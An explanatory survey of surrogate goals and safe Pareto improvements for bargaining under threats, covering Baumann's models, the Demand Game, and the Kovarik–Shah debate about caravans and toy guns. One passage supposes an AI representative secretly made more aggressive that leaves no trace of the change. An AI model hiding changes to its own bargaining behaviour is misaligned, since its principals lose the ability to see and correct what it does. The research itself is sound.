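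The details may not have to be settled in advance. Baumann hopes that future AI systems will work them out if they reason well about game theory and decision theory, or that small errors won't matter much. He also imagines threateners explaining to their future targets how best to set up a surrogate, presumably in return for a design that slightly favors the threateners.

### Many agents with overlapping goals

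Baumann considers what happens if Alice's relatives also want her to stay alive and each of them adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to kill Alice then puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere puts pressure only on her, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life.

Suppose Alice and three relatives would each pay 20 to save her life, and Bob can make only one threat. Threatening to kill her brings in 80 but carries legal risks that he counts as a loss of 30, which leaves 50. If each of the four has a separate surrogate goal, only Alice would pay to stop Bob from making her sphere, so that threat brings in 20. If all four have the goal of preventing the same sphere, he can collect 80 without the legal risks, so he threatens to make the sphere instead.

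A larger group can be a worse target. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that each member has an incentive to hold out and hope the others will pay, and that paying is useless if Bob carries out the threat because someone else refused. People who share a value may also retaliate together. Bob might then prefer separate surrogates because he could threaten the relatives one at a time.

Giving everyone the same surrogate doesn't work when their goals overlap only partly. If Alice and a business partner both dreaded the sphere, but the partner cared little whether she lived, a threat that would otherwise have targeted her alone would also put pressure on him, and he could lose money because he shared her surrogate.

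Baumann proposes an isometric mapping from original goals to surrogates, so that any two agents' surrogates differ exactly as much as their original goals do. The proposal doesn't define the distance between two goals, but a simple version might assign one object to each person's life, such as a platinum sphere for Alice and a gold cube for her brother. If he cares half as much about her life as about his own, he should care half as much about the sphere as about the cube. A threat to make the sphere would then affect the same people to the same degree as a threat to kill Alice.

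Getting everyone to use the same mapping is a difficult coordination problem. Agents who want different surrogates can use long sequences of random numbers to choose them. Agents who want the same surrogate but can't communicate need a Schelling point, an option that each expects the others to choose because it stands out, unlike an arbitrary value such as a diameter of 42.82 cm.

Even if agents find a mapping, individuals may gain by departing from it. An agent with a less common surrogate might receive fewer threats and waste fewer resources responding to them. In the family example, one relative can switch to a surrogate of his own and save 20. Bob keeps threatening to make the shared sphere because he can still collect 60 that way, compared with 50 for threatening Alice's life. But if a second relative switches, the sphere threat brings in only 40, and Bob goes back to threatening Alice's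 life.

Agents might also be drawn to a popular surrogate goal if those who share it are powerful enough to prohibit threats against it. Baumann says it is hard to predict how all this would work without a better understanding of threats among many agents.

### Surrogates whose violation is good

Alice could even choose a surrogate goal whose violation would be good by the standards of *U*. Baumann suggests that her surrogate goal could be to prevent an ideal or nearly ideal outcome. As a small-scale example, suppose Alice would ordinarily love her town to have a free hospital, and her surrogate goal is to prevent one. Bob threatens to build the hospital unless she pays him. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the town gets a free hospital.

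Baumann calls this variant particularly brittle. Without a trigger, Alice would oppose hospitals all the time, which would interfere with her original goals much more than avoiding platinum spheres would. The surrogate goal therefore has to stay dormant until triggered, and if the trigger misclassifies a genuine charity as an extortionist, Alice will oppose the charity.

Credibility is also harder to establish. Judged by *U*, refusing either a sphere threat or a hospital threat saves Alice the 40 she would have handed over, but refusing the hospital threat may also bring her a hospital. Before the trigger operates, she would therefore like to attract hospital threats and ensure that she refuses them, and Bob has reason to suspect that she has arranged this. He must also have the resources to provide the hospital, let alone a nearly ideal world.

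A comment under Baumann's post describes a version that interferes less with Alice's other goals. Alice dreads an excellent world that has a platinum sphere in it but doesn't mind the sphere by itself, so she can still pursue any excellent world without one. The commenter thought this might be worth doing eventually, but not in a first-generation AI built for limited tasks, because a system with enough knowledge to recognise a nearly ideal world can also identify the worst ones.

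### Leaving the choice of surrogate open

Since the conditions are hard to meet, Alice might specify her surrogate indirectly, by caring about whichever surrogate she would choose if she could work out all the details and put them into practice. Baumann takes the idea from indirect normativity, an approach in which an agent's values are whatever it would value after, for example, a century of reflection.

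Bob can't threaten a surrogate goal if he doesn't know what it is. If it could be anything, he may go back to threatening Alice's life, so he has to be able to work out what she would choose, or expect to be able to later. His answer also has to match hers. If he decides on a sphere and she would have chosen a cube, she will ignore his threat, and he will learn that surrogate threats don't work on her. Baumann speculates that the ideal surrogate might make up for this uncertainty by being more favorable to the threatener in other ways.

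*Research priorities for preventing threats* asks whether people could use an indirect surrogate to "pass the buck" to advanced AI, and under what circumstances such an AI would work out how to use surrogate goals by itself. The AI would also need permission to use them. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, in case it acquires bad ones. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human, but only if they had thought of surrogate goals before writing the rule.

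## How uncertainty raises the weight a surrogate needs, 2018 to 2019

Baumann's 2017 proposal requires a surrogate that leaves threats exactly as attractive as before. In a 2018 follow-up post, Baumann explains why this is harder when Alice and Bob lack information about each other. If both know everything relevant, the surrogate needs only an infinitesimal advantage. Suppose killing Alice would cost Bob $10 and making the sphere would cost him $9.99. If she is equally likely to give in to either threat, he never does worse by threatening to make the sphere, and he saves a cent whenever she refuses. Clifton uses the same reasoning in a research agenda, concluding that if the surrogate is slightly cheaper to threaten, a rational threatener would never threaten the target's true goals.

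Now suppose only Bob knows his costs. Alice has chosen a sphere that costs the average threatener slightly less than killing her would, but Bob has a friend in the police and could kill her for $5, so he will still threaten her life. Alice may also have private information, such as how much worse an executed threat would be for her than giving in.

Baumann's remedy is to make the surrogate more threatener-friendly, so that Bob still prefers to threaten it even if some of his private information favors threatening Alice's original goal. But this weakens Alice's bargaining position. In December 2019 Baumann quantified this trade-off in two short notes, one on what Bob knows about his own costs and the other on what he doesn't know about Alice.

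### When only Bob knows his costs

The first note begins after Bob has threatened Alice. If she gives in, she loses *R* and Bob gains *R*. If she refuses, Bob can drop the threat, which leaves both at 0, or carry it out, in which case she loses *T*, which is larger than *R*, and he gets θ. Here θ is Bob's total gain or loss from carrying out the threat, including effects on his reputation and the reactions of third parties. He carries it out only if θ is at least 0.

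Alice doesn't know θ, so she gives in if *R* is less than P(θ ≥ 0) × *T*, where P(θ ≥ 0) is the probability that Bob would carry out his threat. She followed the same rule in the first section's example, where she refused when she put that probability below 0.4, but here Bob has a reason to carry out the threat.

With a surrogate, Bob gets θₒ if he carries out a threat against the original goal and θₛ if he carries out one against the surrogate. Alice loses *T* in the first case and nothing in the second, judged by her original goal. Baumann assumes that Bob fully believes in the surrogate and threatens it whenever θₛ is greater than θₒ. If *p* is the probability that Bob carries out his threat, the surrogate improves Alice's expected result by

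*p* × *T* × P(θₛ > θₒ).

For example, if Bob carries out 30% of his threats, the harm is 100, and 75% of threateners prefer the surrogate, she gains 0.3 × 100 × 0.75 = 22.5.

Baumann estimates what Alice loses by treating the demand as something she and Bob negotiate, and predicts the result with the Nash bargaining solution. Of the deals that both sides prefer to no deal, this rule picks the one that maximises the product of their gains. Each person's gain is how much better the deal is for them than what they would get if the talks failed.

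If the talks fail, Baumann gives Alice −α*T* and Bob −α*C*. Here *C* is Bob's cost of carrying out the threat, so it equals −θ, and α is a number from 0 to 1 for how credible the threat is. He admits that one could choose a different starting point. A payment of *R* then leaves Alice better off by α*T* − *R* and Bob better off by α*C* + *R*. If *R* rises slightly, the product of these gains changes at the rate (α*T* − *R*) − (α*C* + *R*). The product is largest where this rate is zero, which gives

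*R* = α(*T* − *C*)/2.

Suppose *T* is 100, *C* is 10 and α is 1. The two of them would lose 110 in total if the threat were carried out, and the solution divides the saving equally. Alice pays 45, which leaves each of them 55 better off than if the talks had failed.

If making the sphere costs Bob only 2, Alice pays 49. Half of the 8 he saves goes into a higher payment. In general, a cheaper surrogate raises the payment by α(θₛ − θₒ)/2, and a more expensive one has no effect because Bob doesn't use it. Alice's expected bargaining loss is therefore

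(α/2) × E[(θₛ − θₒ)⁺],

where E stands for the average and the small plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

This calculation uses the same *T* for both targets, so Alice has to negotiate over the sphere as though it would harm her as much as death. If she considered only her original goal, *T* would be 0 for the sphere and, under the formula, Bob would pay her.

### How friendly the surrogate should be

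In Baumann's worked example, θₒ and θₛ are normally distributed with means 0 and μ, and each has variance 1. The difference θₛ − θₒ then has mean μ and variance 2. A higher μ means a friendlier surrogate, and one unit of μ is one standard deviation of Bob's private payoff.

The last three columns of the table show Alice's gain minus her bargaining loss if *p* is 0.1 and α is 1.

| μ | Probability of deflection | E[(θₛ − θₒ)⁺] | Net gain, *T* = 10 | Net gain, *T* = 20 | Net gain, *T* = 50 |
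|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2.05 | −0.10 | 0.82 | 3.58 |

A surrogate that is neutral on average, with μ at 0, deflects only half of all threats. Raising μ always deflects more, but each step deflects fewer additional threats than the last and loses more in bargaining. The gain is proportional to the harm, *T*, while the loss doesn't depend on it, so greater harm justifies a higher μ. Raising μ from 0 to 1 is worthwhile if *T* is above about 12, and raising it from 1 to 2 is worthwhile if *T* is above about 26.

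The best μ rises slowly as the stakes grow. It is about 0.2 when *T* is 10 and about 4 when *T* is 1,000. In the second case, Alice gains nearly 100 and loses 2 in bargaining. On these assumptions, someone worried about astronomical harm should therefore accept a very friendly surrogate.

Baumann concludes that private information makes it impossible to combine a high chance of deflection with an arbitrarily small bargaining loss. He adds that for some values of *T*, *p* and α, no surrogate may be worth adopting. In the normal example, a sufficiently unfriendly surrogate always yields a net gain, but the gain can be negligible. If *T* is 2, a surrogate yields a net gain only if it is so unattractive to Bob that it deflects fewer than one threat in 500.

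The size of the trade-off depends on how closely the two costs move together. Baumann's example treats them as independent. If their correlation were 0.9, the variance of their difference would fall from 2 to 0.2, and Alice could deflect 92% of threats with μ at about 0.63 instead of 2. Her bargaining loss would fall by more than two-thirds. This supports Baumann's earlier advice to pick a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten under the same conditions as the original goal.

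Private information also means Alice must give up more to protect each surrogate with another one. The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda warns that Bob must have a reason to prefer every new surrogate to the last, so Alice may end up giving away far more than she would with a single surrogate. With full information, each new surrogate could be only slightly more attractive than the last. But if each has to be one unit more attractive than the previous one, the third is three units more attractive than the original goal.

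### Whether the formula counts the right threats

Baumann holds *p* fixed, even though in his model Bob carries out a threat only if θ is at least 0. Someone who can choose the better of two targets is more likely to find one that meets this condition. Baumann also sets the average of θₒ to 0 for convenience, though he notes that θₒ would more realistically be negative in most cases. Setting the average to 0 doesn't change the formulas above, but it greatly affects who carries out a threat.

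Suppose θₒ averages −2 and θₛ averages −1, so μ is 1. Without the surrogate, 2.3% of threateners would carry out a threat against Alice's life. Adding the surrogate raises the share with at least one threat they would carry out to 17.8%. Most of the additional threats carried out only produce platinum spheres.

More seriously, the formula overstates how much harm the surrogate prevents. Although 76% of threateners prefer to target the sphere, most of them are bluffing and would carry out neither threat. Alice loses nothing by refusing them, whatever they threaten. The threateners who would kill her have an unusually high θₒ. Few of them have an even higher θₛ, so about nine in ten would still rather target her life. The surrogate therefore prevents about a tenth of the harm, rather than the three-quarters the formula implies. To deflect about three-quarters of these dangerous threateners,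 μ would have to be about 3.

The formula works better if Bob has already committed to carrying out any threat he makes. Whether he carries it out then no longer depends on θ, and *p* is the chance that Alice refuses. Since he may have to carry out the threat even at a loss, he has good reason to choose the target that would leave him with the smaller loss.

A change in *p* also affects Alice's decision. Suppose Bob demands 10 and the harm is 100. Without the surrogate, she expects to lose 2.3 by refusing, so she refuses. With it, 15.9% of threateners would make the sphere. Since she now counts the sphere as a loss of 100, she expects to lose 15.9 by refusing and pays the 10 instead. All threateners will then choose the sphere, because that threat gets them paid. Nobody kills Alice, but judged by her original goal, the surrogate has made her worse off, because she now pays 10 every time instead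 of losing 2.3 on average.

The formula for the bargaining loss also leaves out threats that are worth making only because of the surrogate goal. Suppose preparing a threat costs Bob 40, *T* is 100 and α is 1. If killing Alice would cost him 30, he could get only 35 from her, so he leaves her alone. If making the sphere would cost him 10, he could get 45, so he threatens her. The formula gives her loss as 10, half the difference between the two costs, but she actually loses 45.

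Another difficulty is that the Nash solution assumes each side knows what the other would get without a deal, and here only Bob knows θ. Van Damme and Lang (2022) study this kind of situation in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*. In one example, two people must decide who gets a dollar, and each receives 25 cents if they fail to agree. The person more afraid of failure would normally have to accept a lower chance of getting the dollar. But if each person's attitude to risk is private, and both are known to prefer a coin toss to failure, any symmetric procedure that always reaches a deal must give them equal chances.

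This is because if Alice paid more to threateners with lower costs and always reached a deal, every threatener would say his costs were low. So either every threatener gets the same payment or the talks sometimes fail. van Damme and Lang prove that this conflict persists even when the two sides' private information is correlated, provided that each side can transfer value to the other at a constant rate and every combination of private information is possible. They also assume that both sides know some deal is better than failure, which rules out cases where Bob gains more from the harm than Alice loses.

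Baumann's estimate of the bargaining loss can still hold as an average despite this objection. The better of θₛ and θₒ exceeds θₒ by E[(θₛ − θₒ)⁺] on average. If Alice paid every threatener the amount that suits the average one, adding the surrogate would raise her payment by the loss Baumann calculates. But if everyone accepted the deal, nobody would carry out a threat, so *p* would be 0 and the surrogate would have no harm to prevent. The surrogate has value because some threats are still carried out, and the Nash step can't explain why that happens.

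### When Bob is unsure about Alice

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, considers what happens when Bob can't tell how good a target each goal is. Baumann gives each goal a vulnerability, which could be just how much Alice cares about it or could also include Bob's costs and the chance that others will punish him. Bob's estimates of the initial goal's vulnerability, *X*ᵢ, and the surrogate's, *X*ₛ, are random variables, and both agents know how uncertain the estimates are. Bob's utility from threatening a goal of vulnerability *x* is *U*(*x*), which rises with *x*. He threatens the surrogate only if *U*(*X*ₛ) is higher on average than *U*(*X*ᵢ).

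If *U* is a straight line, only the average vulnerabilities matter, and the surrogate again needs only a tiny advantage. But Bob may also care about risk. Suppose he knows that the original goal has a vulnerability of 100, while the surrogate is equally likely to have a vulnerability of 0 or 220. The surrogate's average is higher, at 110. But if *U* is the square root of vulnerability, the original goal gives him 10 and the surrogate gives him an average of 7.4, so he threatens Alice's life. If *U* is the square of vulnerability, he threatens the surrogate.

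Baumann says that whenever the surrogate might turn out less vulnerable than the original goal, some *U* will make Bob prefer the original, which is true if Bob knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, but not in general. Suppose Bob's two estimates are independent and equally uncertain, except that the surrogate's is shifted slightly upwards. He then prefers the surrogate under every increasing *U*, even though it may still turn out less vulnerable. Extra uncertainty about the surrogate is what makes it less attractive to Bob.

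For a more exact result, Baumann assumes that both vulnerabilities are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. This is plausible if vulnerability is the product of many independent factors. The logarithms have means μᵢ and μₛ and standard deviations σᵢ and σₛ. If *U*(*x*) = *x*ᵃ, with *a* greater than 0, the average of *U*(*X*) is exp(*a*μ + *a*²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by *a* gives the condition under which Bob threatens the surrogate:

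μₛ + *a*σₛ²/2 > μᵢ + *a*σᵢ²/2.

Suppose Bob knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, so σᵢ is 0, while σₛ is 1 and *a* is 0.5. The condition becomes μₛ > μᵢ − 0.25. The average of a lognormal variable is exp(μ + σ²/2), so the surrogate's average vulnerability must be more than exp(0.25) times the original's, or about 28% higher. This required gap grows as *a* approaches 0, but never exceeds 65%. If *a* is 1, equal averages are enough, and if *a* is 2, the surrogate's average can be up to 39% lower.

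Baumann contrasts this with *U*(*x*) = 1 − 1/*x*. Here Bob gains little from extra vulnerability once it is high, but does very badly if he threatens something Alice hardly cares about. The condition becomes

μₛ − σₛ²/2 > μᵢ − σᵢ²/2.

Bob's uncertainty now puts the surrogate at a disadvantage. If he is sure about the original goal (σᵢ = 0) and σₛ is 1, the surrogate's average vulnerability must be about 2.7 times as high as the original goal's. The table shows how quickly this requirement grows with σₛ when σᵢ is 0.

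| Uncertainty about the surrogate (σₛ) | Average vulnerability needed if *U* = *x*^0.5 | Average vulnerability needed if *U* = 1 − 1/*x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.06 times the original | 1.28 times the original |
| 1 | 1.28 times the original | 2.7 times the original |
| 2 | 2.7 times the original | 55 times the original |

Baumann doesn't say how much Alice loses from a given vulnerability, but the Nash formula from the other note gives a rough idea. Suppose vulnerability equals the loss she would bargain over, which is 100 for her life, and Bob would lose 10 by carrying out either threat. She would pay 45 to save her life. She would pay 59 to protect a surrogate she cares about 28% more than her life, and 131 to protect one she cares about 2.7 times as much, which is more than she would have lost if Bob had killed her.

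The last figure probably exaggerates the problem. Under *U* = 1 − 1/*x*, Bob's loss has no limit as Alice's vulnerability approaches zero, but in practice he can lose little more than the resources he uses to carry out the threat and some of his reputation. Baumann is unsure whether real threateners have preferences that lead to a strong trade-off.

The table also suggests that Alice gains more by reducing Bob's uncertainty than by adding weight. If she reduces σₛ from 1 to 0.5, the requirement under *U* = 1 − 1/*x* falls from 2.7 to 1.28. But Baumann expects that she can mostly influence μₛ, since σₛ depends on how well Bob can judge her. She may then have to offset his doubts with a more attractive target, an idea that DiGiovanni later expressed as a ratio between the costs of the two threats.

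### Why a quiet surrogate is hard to believe

Bob's doubts are hard to remove. He can tell that Alice wants to live if she wears a seat belt and sees her doctor, but a surrogate that doesn't affect her everyday decisions leaves no such evidence. The second main point of Baumann's 2018 post was that if behaviour is the main evidence about values, a surrogate can't be both credible and free of interference with Alice's other goals. This conflict is complete for a dormant surrogate, because Bob has nothing to observe before the first threat.

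Alice could spend money on her surrogate goal to make it credible, perhaps by paying people to search for platinum spheres and melt them down. Baumann points out that this creates another trade-off, because the money no longer serves her original goals.

Such spending may not convince Bob anyway. In the first section's example, if Alice's surrogate goal is genuine and Bob believes her, it saves her 30 of the 58 she expects to lose. If she only pretends to have the goal and he believes her, she can refuse every demand and save all 58. She would therefore be willing to spend more on the search for spheres if she were faking than if her goal were genuine.

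More observation won't necessarily help either. Clifton shows this with the ultimatum game in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*. A responder who rejects unfair offers may dislike unfairness, or may want a reputation for toughness that will bring better offers later. In Clifton's example, offers below 40% of the pot count as unfair, and the responder rejects anything below 20%. Dislike of unfairness could account for 15 percentage points of this threshold and reputation for 5, or the other way round. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing more games can't distinguish them.

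The difference matters when a proposer meets the responder in a single game where reputation plays no role. Suppose unfairness actually accounts for 15 points, but the proposer is 90% confident that it accounts for only 5. An offer of just over 15% is safe and leaves him with about 85% of the pot. An offer of just over 5% gives him an expected 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%, so he makes the lower offer. The responder rejects it and both get nothing.

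Bob would face the same problem if he watched Alice melt down platinum spheres, since she would do this whether she dreaded them or just wanted threateners to think she did. His conclusion would depend heavily on what he believed beforehand, and almost nobody starts out believing that people dread platinum spheres.

According to the Effective Altruism Foundation agenda, advanced AI systems will probably have this difficulty too, because their goals are unlikely to be easy to identify. The agenda suggests a zero-knowledge proof as one possibility. This is a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. Alice could use one to prove she has the surrogate goal without revealing how she will respond to a threat. Baumann hopes that designers can make the goals of AI systems visible to everyone, which would remove the need for costly displays.

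The fuller version of the 2018 post adds that threateners often don't study their targets individually. In a fistfight, Baumann writes, your opponent aims for your face because people in general dislike being punched there. If you announce that you would find a light tap on the chest even worse, he has no reason to believe you. He would change his habits only if a large part of the population adopted the same surrogate and reacted to it in the same way. Baumann suggests this may partly explain why surrogate goals are rare in practice.

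A threatened act can also do more than make Alice's outcome worse. In the fistfight, a punch may knock her unconscious and stop her from fighting back, which a tap on the chest never does. To make the tap a full substitute, Alice would have to stop fighting after a tap as often as a punch would have knocked her out. Baumann thinks such effects are hard to imitate credibly, and an opponent who mainly wants to stop her from hitting back will still aim for her face.

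## Whether a harmless target changes how the agent bargains, debated since 2021

Baumann wants Alice to respond to a threat to make a platinum sphere as she would have to a threat to her life. But with the surrogate goal, refusing is much safer for everything she originally cared about, and people with less to fear often take more risks. If Alice or her designers bargain harder as a result, Bob will lose by threatening to make the sphere and may go back to threatening her life. Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about how serious this problem is and whether anything can prevent it.

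### Instructions to a representative

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022; shorter version 2021) recasts surrogate goals as instructions to a delegate. In its model, principals have representatives bargain for them because they trust the representatives' judgment more than their own. The principals don't tell the representatives what to demand, but they can rule out some actions and tell the representatives to value outcomes differently from the way the principals do. A surrogate goal is an instruction of this kind, given to an AI system or to one's own future self.

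Their main example is the Demand Game. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where oil has been found. Each parliament appoints a commission, one led by Alice and the other by Bob, which chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If both commissions make demands with armies, the countries fight a devastating war. If only one country has an army, it invades the other, gaining 5 while the victim loses 5. Each commission does better with an army whatever the other does, so by default both raise one.

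The parliaments can improve on this by telling the commissions to send only their leaders and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were a war. They could do this with a contract that pays the commissions according to the last column of the table. Aliceland's number comes first in each pair.

| What the commissions do | Result with armies | Real result with leaders only | Result the commissions are paid for |
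|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions now bargain over the same numbers as in the game with armies, so the parliaments can expect them to make the same demands. If Alice and Bob would have gone to war, their leaders clash instead and each country gets 1 rather than −3, while all other outcomes stay the same. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission makes a demand one time in four. With armies, this leads to war one time in 16 and gives each country 0.75 on average. The new instructions raise that average to 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the improvement safe because neither country can end up worse off however the commissions decide, so the parliaments don't need to estimate these probabilities.

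The instruction to dread a clash between leaders is essential. If the parliaments only banned armies, making a demand would always get a country more than refraining, so both commissions would make one and each country would get 1. There would be no war, but a country that would have got the desert without a fight would now get 1 instead of 2.

Each parliament also has to make its instruction conditional on the other parliament giving the same one. If Aliceland gave up its army unconditionally, Bobbesia could keep its own and take 5. A surrogate goal is meant to work without such an agreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an improvement unilateral if only one side changes its representative's instructions while the other pursues its own interests as usual. Only one side then needs to be able to make a commitment that the other can see. Bob doesn't have to promise Alice anything, because threatening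 the sphere is in his own interest.

If only Alice can bind herself, she might prefer to commit to never conceding and not care how Bob fares. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that Bob may retaliate, an argument similar to Baumann's for threatener-neutral surrogates. Bob has no such reason to resist safe improvements, since he benefits from a reputation for accepting them.

The benefit of a surrogate goal depends on the representatives making the same demands as they would without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an action that is always worse than some other, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. But a parliament that knows a clash will be harmless might appoint a more stubborn commissioner, and neither assumption rules this out.

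### The caravan and the bandits

Vojta Kovarik made this the main objection in *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals* (2021). Kovarik argues that a safe Pareto improvement works fully as intended only if everyone otherwise acts as though such improvements didn't exist. Suppose the principals have already sent out representatives whose orders they can't change, and a fairy nobody has heard of offers a contract that replaces the worst outcomes with milder ones. The principals can safely sign, because none of them could have prepared for the offer. Real principals would know about the offer in advance, so they could prepare for it.

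In Kovarik's example, Alice is a merchant who sends a caravan through a forest where Bob leads a band of bandits. Her goods are worth 10, and each side normally spends 1 on food. If the bandits ambush the caravan with guns and it gives in, goods worth 2 get trampled and the two sides split the other 8, so each ends up with 3 after food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures people on both sides, leaving each side with −2. If the bandits leave the caravan alone and forage for food, Alice gets 9 and Bob gets 0.

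Kovarik assumes that the caravan normally gives in. If it resisted more than three times in five, ambushes wouldn't be profitable, and Bob would have little reason to be a bandit.

In the discussion that followed, the bandits can come unarmed or with toy guns. If the caravan gives in, nothing gets trampled and each side gets 4. If it resists, Alice keeps all her goods and Bob still has to pay for his food.

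| Alice's orders to the caravan | Bandits carry real guns | Bandits carry toy guns |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | Alice 3, Bob 3 | Alice 4, Bob 4 |
| Resist | Alice −2, Bob −2 | Alice 9, Bob −1 |

If the caravan's orders to give in stayed fixed, toy guns would make both sides better off. But Alice chooses the orders, and if she expects toy guns, she gets 9 by ordering the caravan to resist and only 4 by ordering it to give in. Bob does better with toy guns whatever she orders, getting 4 instead of 3 if the caravan gives in and −1 instead of −2 if it resists. If they choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is that the bandits carry toy guns and the caravan resists, which leaves Bob with −1 instead of the 3 he used to get.

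Alice has this incentive even if many bandits still carry real guns. Suppose a share ε of them do. On average, she gets 9(1 − ε) − 2ε if she always resists and 4(1 − ε) + 3ε if she always gives in, so resisting is better whenever ε is below 0.5. If one bandit in ten is armed, she gets 7.9 by resisting and 3.9 by giving in.

Representatives can become more aggressive without anyone planning it. Kovarik imagines a principal who notices that safe improvements have become common and over the years, perhaps without realising it, comes to favour representatives who bargain more aggressively. Even if everyone picked representatives at random, merchants with tougher caravans would earn more and gradually replace the others. A principal could also tell an AI representative to make itself more aggressive and leave no trace of having done so.

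Bandits who foresee this have reason to keep their real guns. If Alice can see what they carry before she gives her orders, she will order the caravan to give in to real guns and resist toys, so Bob gets 3 with real guns and −1 with toys. Even a modest risk that she finds out can make switching to toys a bad choice. Suppose she expects real guns and has ordered the caravan to give in. If Bob switches and there is a probability δ that she learns of it in time to change her orders, his expected payoff is 4(1 − δ) − δ, which is less than 3 if δ is above 0.2.

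In the worst case, Bob keeps his real guns to make Alice give in, but Alice expects toy guns and has ordered the caravan to resist. This leads to the kind of fight the toy guns were meant to prevent, and both get −2.

If the bandits switch and lose money, Bob might take up farming, which Kovarik values at 1. Few people would regret that. But suppose Bob's men are rangers who demand payment for keeping monsters out of the forest. If they leave, Alice would get −1 by using the road, so she stops trading. She now gets 0 and Bob gets 1, whereas they used to get 3 each.

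Kovarik allows that toy guns may work. If the same merchants and bandits deal with each other indefinitely, the merchants may keep giving in to toy guns because the bandits would otherwise go back to real ones. The outcome depends on how often people meet, what they can observe, and who commits first, so it can't be determined by analyzing a single robbery.

### A caravan that acts alone

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that Kovarik was treating the arrangement as an agreement between two sides, when the caravan could adopt it alone. It could commit to treating toy guns like real ones. Anyone hit by a toy dart would fall down and play dead until the robbery was over, and the caravan would resist toy guns as often as it would have resisted real ones. Bandits who would rather not kill people, or who find toys cheaper, would then switch to toy guns. If they kept their real guns,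 the caravan would be no worse off.

Another commenter suggested that, to avoid attracting more robberies, the caravan should honour toy guns only if the bandits somehow make a toy attack almost as burdensome for themselves as a real one. A reply accepted this but recommended leaving toy attacks somewhat less burdensome, as an incentive to switch. This is no longer strictly a safe Pareto improvement, because Alice may face some extra robberies, but it could still help her a lot on average.

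Kovarik accepted that a commitment by one side could be useful but thought the objection still applied. Once the bandits carry toy guns, Alice gains by making her caravan tougher. If the bandits expect this, they will commit to real guns first to stop her. Each side may believe it is moving first, in which case Alice commits to resisting and the bandits commit to real guns.

Shah answered that the point is for Alice to commit to not becoming tougher, and to keep that commitment. An AI that would break it is badly designed, and people who wanted to use surrogate goals wouldn't build one. Shah compared the case to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts $1,000 in an open box, and puts $1 million in a closed box only if it has predicted that you will leave the open one alone. Once the boxes are filled, you would get $1,000 more by taking both, but the people who find the million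 are those who can be relied on to take only the closed box. Similarly, Alice would gain by resisting once the bandits have left their guns at home, but they will leave them there only if they expect her not to resist.

### Responding alike and choosing the same policy

The two turned out to have different commitments in mind. Kovarik meant a promise to respond to toy guns the same way as to real ones. Alice keeps this promise if she orders her caravan to resist both, which is also her most profitable order as long as most bandits carry toy guns.

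Shah's version also requires Alice to respond to toy guns as she would respond to real guns if those were the only kind. In a forest with only real guns, she would give in, because giving in gets her 3 and resisting gets her −2. She must therefore give in to toy guns too, even though resisting them would get her 9.

Shah argued that bandits should switch to toys only for merchants who have made this fuller promise. If Alice promises only to respond to toys and real weapons alike, she can still order resistance because toys make it less dangerous, and Bob may do worse than if he had come armed.

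Whether the surrogate changes how Alice bargains depends on more than the weight she gives it. Under either promise, she gives toy guns exactly as much weight as real ones when the caravan meets the bandits. But she can become less willing to give in to both if she decided how willing to be while thinking about how little a toy gun can hurt her.

Kovarik agreed with Shah's distinction and said it explained the disagreement. Kovarik could see how someone might commit to responding to toy guns and real guns alike, but had no idea how anyone could commit to choosing a policy as if toy guns didn't exist. A world without toy guns might have had such a different history that nobody could say what Alice would have done in it, or even who would count as Alice.

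They were also imagining different situations. Shah was thinking of a single AI system, far more powerful than any rival on Earth, that pursues humanity's values and may have to coordinate with other civilisations. Kovarik was thinking of many people and companies whose AI systems deal with one another repeatedly, and who lose out if competitors use more aggressive systems. Kovarik granted that the fuller promise is more realistic for Shah's dominant AI. Shah hadn't considered the competitive case and found it helpful, but suggested that one company could still gain by building a reputation for honouring toy guns, because bandits would then use toys against that company and real guns against everyone else.

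Kovarik thinks such a reputation doesn't solve the problem. Bandits may be able to see that a caravan treats real and toy guns alike, but they can't easily see whether it would give in more often if toy guns had never been invented. Shah fully agreed that surrogate goals are tricky to apply in practice, but wouldn't call this an objection. Kovarik considers it one because surrogate goals fail in more settings than people might initially expect.

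### Lawyers paid by contract

Oesterheld replied separately that Kovarik's main point was already familiar but the assumption behind it wasn't that unrealistic. Oesterheld granted that delay can cause trouble. A plan to hand one's resources to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years might change many decisions made in the meantime, including how to train the AI. But an agent that changes its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goals. Keeping everything else the same is also easier if the arrangement covers only one isolated dispute.

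In Oesterheld's example, two people leave a dispute to their lawyers. Both clients sign a contract to pay their lawyers only in proportion to the results of the substitute game, in which a harmless clash counts as a disaster. The lawyers may know that their clients don't care about the surrogate, but they still earn the most by bargaining as if it mattered. Even if a client begs the lawyer never to give in, the lawyer would lose money by complying.

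The same contract would work for the leader of Alice's caravan. Alice would pay the leader 3 for giving in to toy guns and charge the leader 2 for resisting them, just as if the guns were real. Alice would prefer resistance, which gives her 9, but the leader would give in, because 3 is better than −2.

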